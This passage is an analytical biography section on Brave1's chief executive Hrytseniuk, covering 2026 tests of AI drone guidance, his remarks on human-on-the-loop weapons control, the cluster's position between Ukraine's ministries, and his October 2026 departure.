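A year later, the evidence was strongest for the second step, help at the end of the flight. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 tested automatic guidance from seven companies, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to find and hit a moving armoured vehicle without the pilot touching the controls. A company passed if it succeeded in two of three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry and Brave1 recommended their products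 for purchase.

This was the first large test of the technology with one scenario and clear criteria, but three attempts provide little evidence about reliability. A product that hits its target half the time would have an even chance of passing. The test also did not measure whether one person could control several drones.

The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but did not give the starting number. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) reported that in August 46 AI products were available on Brave1 Market and more than 200 companies were working on AI drones. The ministry aimed to equip every drone at the front with machine vision and AI. In September it said that units used more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems, almost the same number as a year earlier. If the two counts are comparable,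 much of the growth came from wider use of existing kinds of system.

Ground robots could also take soldiers out of danger. Hrytseniuk reported 175 grants to their developers in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). In May he said that robots had carried out more than 10,000 supply missions in April, up from 9,000 in March, according to Altman's *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine's Ground Robot Arsenal* (2026). He also said that month that interceptor pilots could work from anywhere in the world. Both changes protect people, but neither reduces the number of operators unless each operator can handle more machines, and he published no figures on the number of machines per operator.

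### Human control and the risks of AI

Hrytseniuk spoke more readily about AI's military potential than about its dangers. In September 2025 he told Radio NV that AI was "far more powerful than even nuclear weapons in some respects". He said it could in theory make large wars impossible if one side could neutralise an adversary instantly. But much had to happen first, he said, and developers had not yet realised even 30 per cent of autonomy's potential. When the interviewer raised the danger of letting AI make lethal decisions, he replied that "any technology must include safeguards" against hitting the wrong targets, but declined to describe them.

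In May 2026, The War Zone asked Hrytseniuk how Ukraine used AI in its interceptors. He answered that a human was sometimes in the loop, "but mostly we use human-on-the-loop". According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, "in the loop" usually means that a system can use force only after a person authorises it. "On the loop" usually means that the system selects and attacks targets without authorisation while a person supervises and can override it. Hrytseniuk said that people could arm and disarm the system or cancel a decision, but that waiting for them to approve each decision made the system less effective against Shaheds.

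In the second part of the interview, Hrytseniuk discussed armed ground robots. He first said that their AI recognised and tracked drones and gave the operator recommendations. After a question about shooting down drones, Altman asked whether the systems found a target, worked out its distance and speed, and opened fire on their own. Hrytseniuk replied "Yes" and refused to go into detail. He had said earlier that armed robots also attacked Russian soldiers and vehicles, but he did not say whether they could open fire on people without an operator's decision.

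The official position sounds stricter. When the ministry reported the September 2026 test, it said that it and Brave1 followed ethical principles and that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". The two statements may describe similar systems. One Brave1 participant automated 95 per cent of the work of intercepting a Shahed, but the operator still chose the target and gave the command to attack, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*. Hrytseniuk may have called such a system "on the loop" because the drone did the rest by itself, although a system that needs a person to authorise the attack is usually called "in the loop". His "Yes" to Altman is harder to reconcile with the ministry's rule, unless the rule covers only strikes on ground targets or switching the system on counts as the decision.

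In these interviews, he did not discuss who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon hit the wrong target or whether international rules should limit such weapons.

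## Changes at the ministries and his departure in October 2026

In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had started Brave1 as digital minister, became minister of defence, the ministry whose troops used Brave1's products. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister under Fedorov since 2019, was acting head of the Digital Ministry, which paid for those products, until July.

dev.ua asked Hrytseniuk about a week later whether the reshuffle would affect the cluster. He answered that "institutionally we do not expect any changes", since eight institutions had founded Brave1 and it would go on working closely with both ministries. He did expect changes at the Ministry of Defence, which he said clearly needed serious reform, and he thought Brave1 would benefit from them.

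The interviewer also asked whether anyone had offered him a higher post at the Digital Ministry or a move to the Ministry of Defence with Fedorov. Hrytseniuk said he had a lot of work to do where he was and was "not considering moving anywhere". He did not say whether he had received an offer.

Bornyakov faced a similar question in February about whether Fedorov still influenced the Digital Ministry. According to dev.ua, he called it "not influence, but strategic synergy" and gave Brave1 as an example of a project the two ministries shared. He insisted that the Digital Ministry still made its own decisions on staff and new services.

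### Which ministry controlled Brave1

In legal terms, Brave1 operated through the Innovation Development Fund, so whichever ministry held the Fund had formal control of Brave1. The Cabinet of Ministers had placed the Fund under the Digital Ministry by an order of 27 December 2022. The ministry cited that order in its 11 February 2026 budget plan for the Fund, which Bornyakov signed. The Fund had therefore stayed under the Digital Ministry when Fedorov moved to the Ministry of Defence.

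Bornyakov soon favoured a transfer. In May he told a Forbes Ukraine business breakfast that his ministry was gradually handing its defence work to the Ministry of Defence, according to dev.ua's *We are ready to transfer to them everything related to defense innovations*. The government was discussing whether to move Brave1 as well, and he thought it would.

Around the end of June, a dev.ua journalist asked Hrytseniuk about the transfer, and he agreed with it. He had expected no institutional change in January, but now called the transfer logical and said it would happen "sooner or later". He did not treat it as urgent, saying it would simplify work with the Ministry of Defence but was otherwise "only a budget line under which ministry". Dev.ua's headline presented his comments as confirmation of the transfer, although he was plainly talking about something that had not yet happened.

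His description understates what the controlling ministry could do. In January 2026 the Digital Ministry amended the Fund's statute by its own order. It also set the Fund's yearly targets and planned to raise its capital during 2026 from 7.7 billion to 12.7 billion hryvnias. A transfer would presumably have given these powers to the Ministry of Defence. The transfer would probably have needed another Cabinet order like the one of 2022.

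No such order has been found, and two later documents suggest that the Digital Ministry kept its role. One is a parliamentary committee transcript in which Natalia Denikeieva, a deputy at the ministry, appears as the official responsible for the Brave1 platform. The hearing probably took place after Bornyakov had left the ministry, because another deputy already held the European integration portfolio he had held in February.

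The other document is a revised budget plan of 21 August 2026, signed by the new digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk. It set aside 2.4 billion hryvnias for testing robots, drones and other special technologies, partly in combat conditions, which shows that the ministry was still funding military technology that summer. But the plan covers a separate programme and mentions neither Brave1 nor the Fund, so it is only indirect evidence about them. Brave1 was probably still under the Digital Ministry when Hrytseniuk left.

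### Joint plans with the Ministry of Defence

The Ministry of Defence had considerable influence over Brave1 even without formal control. The Ukrainian news outlet hromadske reported that when Fedorov later listed what he had done as defence minister, he included a 70 per cent prepayment for orders that units placed with e-Points on Brave1 Market. Manufacturers could use this advance to buy parts.

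At Brave1 Advantage, the event where Hrytseniuk discussed the transfer, the cluster announced 53 new grant priorities that it had added at the ministry's direction, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*. They included missile components, underwater drones, laser weapons and electronic warfare against glide bombs. The usual limit of 8 million hryvnias per grant still applied.

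Fedorov announced the results of the explosives competition, which Brave1 had been running since the winter. Six Ukrainian companies won and would produce TNT, RDX and other explosives. Their projects were worth 944 million hryvnias, of which the state would pay 620 million.

The ministry and Brave1 then set out their plans to the end of 2026. They would hold new competitions with more than 100 million hryvnias available per project, for technologies that need a lot of capital:

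- missiles launched from drones
- defences against glide bombs
- Ukrainian-made radars
- microwave weapons and laser air defence
- humanoid robots

Brave1 also signed agreements with two large foreign manufacturers, Airbus and the Swedish company Saab, under a new initiative called Brave Prime. Airbus (2026) dated its memorandum to 1 July and called it Brave1's first strategic industrial partnership with a Western company. Airbus and Brave1 planned joint task forces on projects ranging from early research to modernising equipment already in use, and Airbus would test its technology in Ukraine through Brave1.

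In June the Cabinet created Brave International, a common set of rules for grant competitions with NATO and with partner countries such as Norway, France, Germany and Lithuania. Foreign developers could also take part. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced the decision in *Over €100 million for defense technologies*, and Bornyakov announced it for the Digital Ministry, as dev.ua reported in *Brave1 will now be able to fund defense startups from other countries*.

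### Fedorov's dismissal and the supervisory board

On 15 July, about two weeks after the Airbus agreement, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Fedorov would not be in the new government, which Serhii Koretskyi was to lead. According to *Zelensky vs Fedorov* (Nieczypor, 2026), an analysis for the Polish Centre for Eastern Studies, Zelensky said the reason was Fedorov's conflict with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, while Fedorov accused Syrskyi and the General Staff of sabotaging the reform of mobilisation. Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities from 16 July, and on 21 July Zelensky dismissed Syrskyi too (Nieczypor, 2026, *Change of commander-in-chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine*).

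On 16 July Fedorov himself connected these events with Brave1, saying it was important to watch what would happen to the cluster and to the Digital Ministry, according to the regional news site Puls Zaporizhzhia. The new digital minister, Ferchuk, had been a deputy minister of defence. dev.ua's *For civilian technologies in Ukraine, they want to create their own analogue* reported that one of her aims was to give civilian technology the kind of support that Brave1 gave military developers. That suggests she thought well of the model, but it does not show what she planned for Brave1 or its managers.

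Bornyakov left the ministry when Ferchuk arrived. By 6 August, when the news site Glavcom reported his new post, he had become chair of Brave1's supervisory board. In dev.ua's *Oleksandr Bornyakov headed the Supervisory Board of the Brave1 cluster*, he named three priorities:

- changing the grant model so that new products go into serial supply to the armed forces
- creating a system for exporting Ukrainian defence technology
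- making Brave1 a key platform for international investors

The first of these matched the Accounting Chamber's concern about whether funded products reached practical use. Exports and foreign investment could give manufacturers income beyond state orders, though in wartime the state must also ensure that exports don't leave its own troops short.

Bornyakov said that he had previously coordinated and launched changes from within the state, and that his role now was to "ask the right questions, demand results" and help Brave1 move faster. As chairman, he was above Hrytseniuk and had real power. According to the Accounting Chamber's follow-up report, the supervisory board of the Fund, which is probably the same board under its legal name, considers Brave1 grant applications. Bornyakov already knew the cluster well, and he and Hrytseniuk knew each other's work because Bornyakov had been a deputy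 minister throughout Hrytseniuk's time at the Digital Ministry.

Liubov Shypovych, director and co-founder of the charitable foundation Dignitas, became deputy chair of Brave1's supervisory board at the end of August. Her task was to coordinate work between developers, the state, volunteers and the military, according to LB.ua's *Заступницею голови наглядової ради Brave1 стала співзасновниця БФ Dignitas Любов Шипович* (2026).

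### A Ukrainian DARPA

That August there was also discussion of whether Brave1 could grow into a Ukrainian version of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. DARPA pays companies and universities to try to develop risky technologies that may take years to produce a weapon, and accepts that many will fail. Other parts of the US military then decide what to buy.

Ihor Fedirko, executive director of the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, an association of arms manufacturers, supported the idea. In РБК-Україна's *Чи стане Brave1 українською DARPA та чи буде зброя на фронті*, he called Brave1 the best thing that had happened to defence technology in Ukraine and a possible first step towards such an agency. His support is unsurprising, since the association's members stand to gain from a larger Brave1.

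Fedirko had also expected Brave1 to take on a more immediate job. The European Union had lent Ukraine money for military equipment on condition that Ukraine bought it through tenders. Before officials can hold a tender, they need a document setting out what the equipment must be able to do. The General Staff was responsible for these requirements, and new "competence centres", set up jointly with the Ministry of Defence, were supposed to check them and pass them to the procurement agency. The centres were also meant to collect knowledge and data from the front to inform the minister's decisions.

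Fedirko had thought Brave1 would do this work, but the ministry and the General Staff chose a separate structure. He said the centres still had no heads in August. In half a year, officials had prepared only four sets of requirements. After the industry raised the alarm, they produced 80 to 85 per cent of the missing sets within days, but he expected the final deliveries from some of the tenders to be delayed until 2027.

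These two roles would place conflicting demands on Brave1. An agency like DARPA looks for weapons that don't exist yet, while someone who writes requirements for a tender has to know exactly what factories can deliver in the next few months. Under Hrytseniuk, Brave1 did some of both. Its ordinary grants and the Market served the current war, while the competitions planned for late 2026, including those for microwave weapons and humanoid robots, were closer to DARPA's model.

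Brave1 was also still formally tied to a civilian ministry, whereas DARPA belongs to the US defence department. The transfer that Bornyakov and Hrytseniuk had expected would have removed that difference, but it would not by itself have given Brave1 the money or patience for long research projects.

### The announcement of 19 October

Hrytseniuk remained head of Brave1 through the summer and into the autumn. He spoke publicly in that role at the beginning of September, when LB.ua reported his account of new defences against jet-powered drones, and again on 1 October, when he discussed interceptor production.

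On 19 October Brave1 announced on Facebook that Hrytseniuk was leaving as chief executive after about 17 months in the post. The cluster said the rest of its management team would stay. LB.ua reported that Viktor Rudenko would continue to run the Innovation Development Fund and that Iryna Zabolotna, Brave1's chief operating officer, would concentrate on developing the cluster during the transition.

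Zabolotna had already spoken for Brave1 in public, including in a long interview with the television channel 24 Kanal in August about how the cluster worked, its successes and its plans. The announcement gave her responsibility for the cluster's development, but did not make clear whether she also took over all of Hrytseniuk's powers as acting head.

Militarnyi did not give a reason for his departure, mention a new job or include any comment from him. It is unclear whether he resigned or was asked to leave.

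Hrytseniuk left three months after Fedorov was dismissed, but the order of events does not show that one caused the other. Fedorov had founded Brave1, and Hrytseniuk had worked under him at the Digital Ministry, but neither Brave1 nor the press reports of 19 October are known to have linked the two departures. Rudenko and Zabolotna kept their posts when Hrytseniuk left. The new minister or the new board may have wanted a different chief executive, but he may equally have chosen to leave for his own reasons.

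Brave1 did not name a successor that day, and there was no sign of an appointment by early December 2026. Hrytseniuk's position since October is also unclear.
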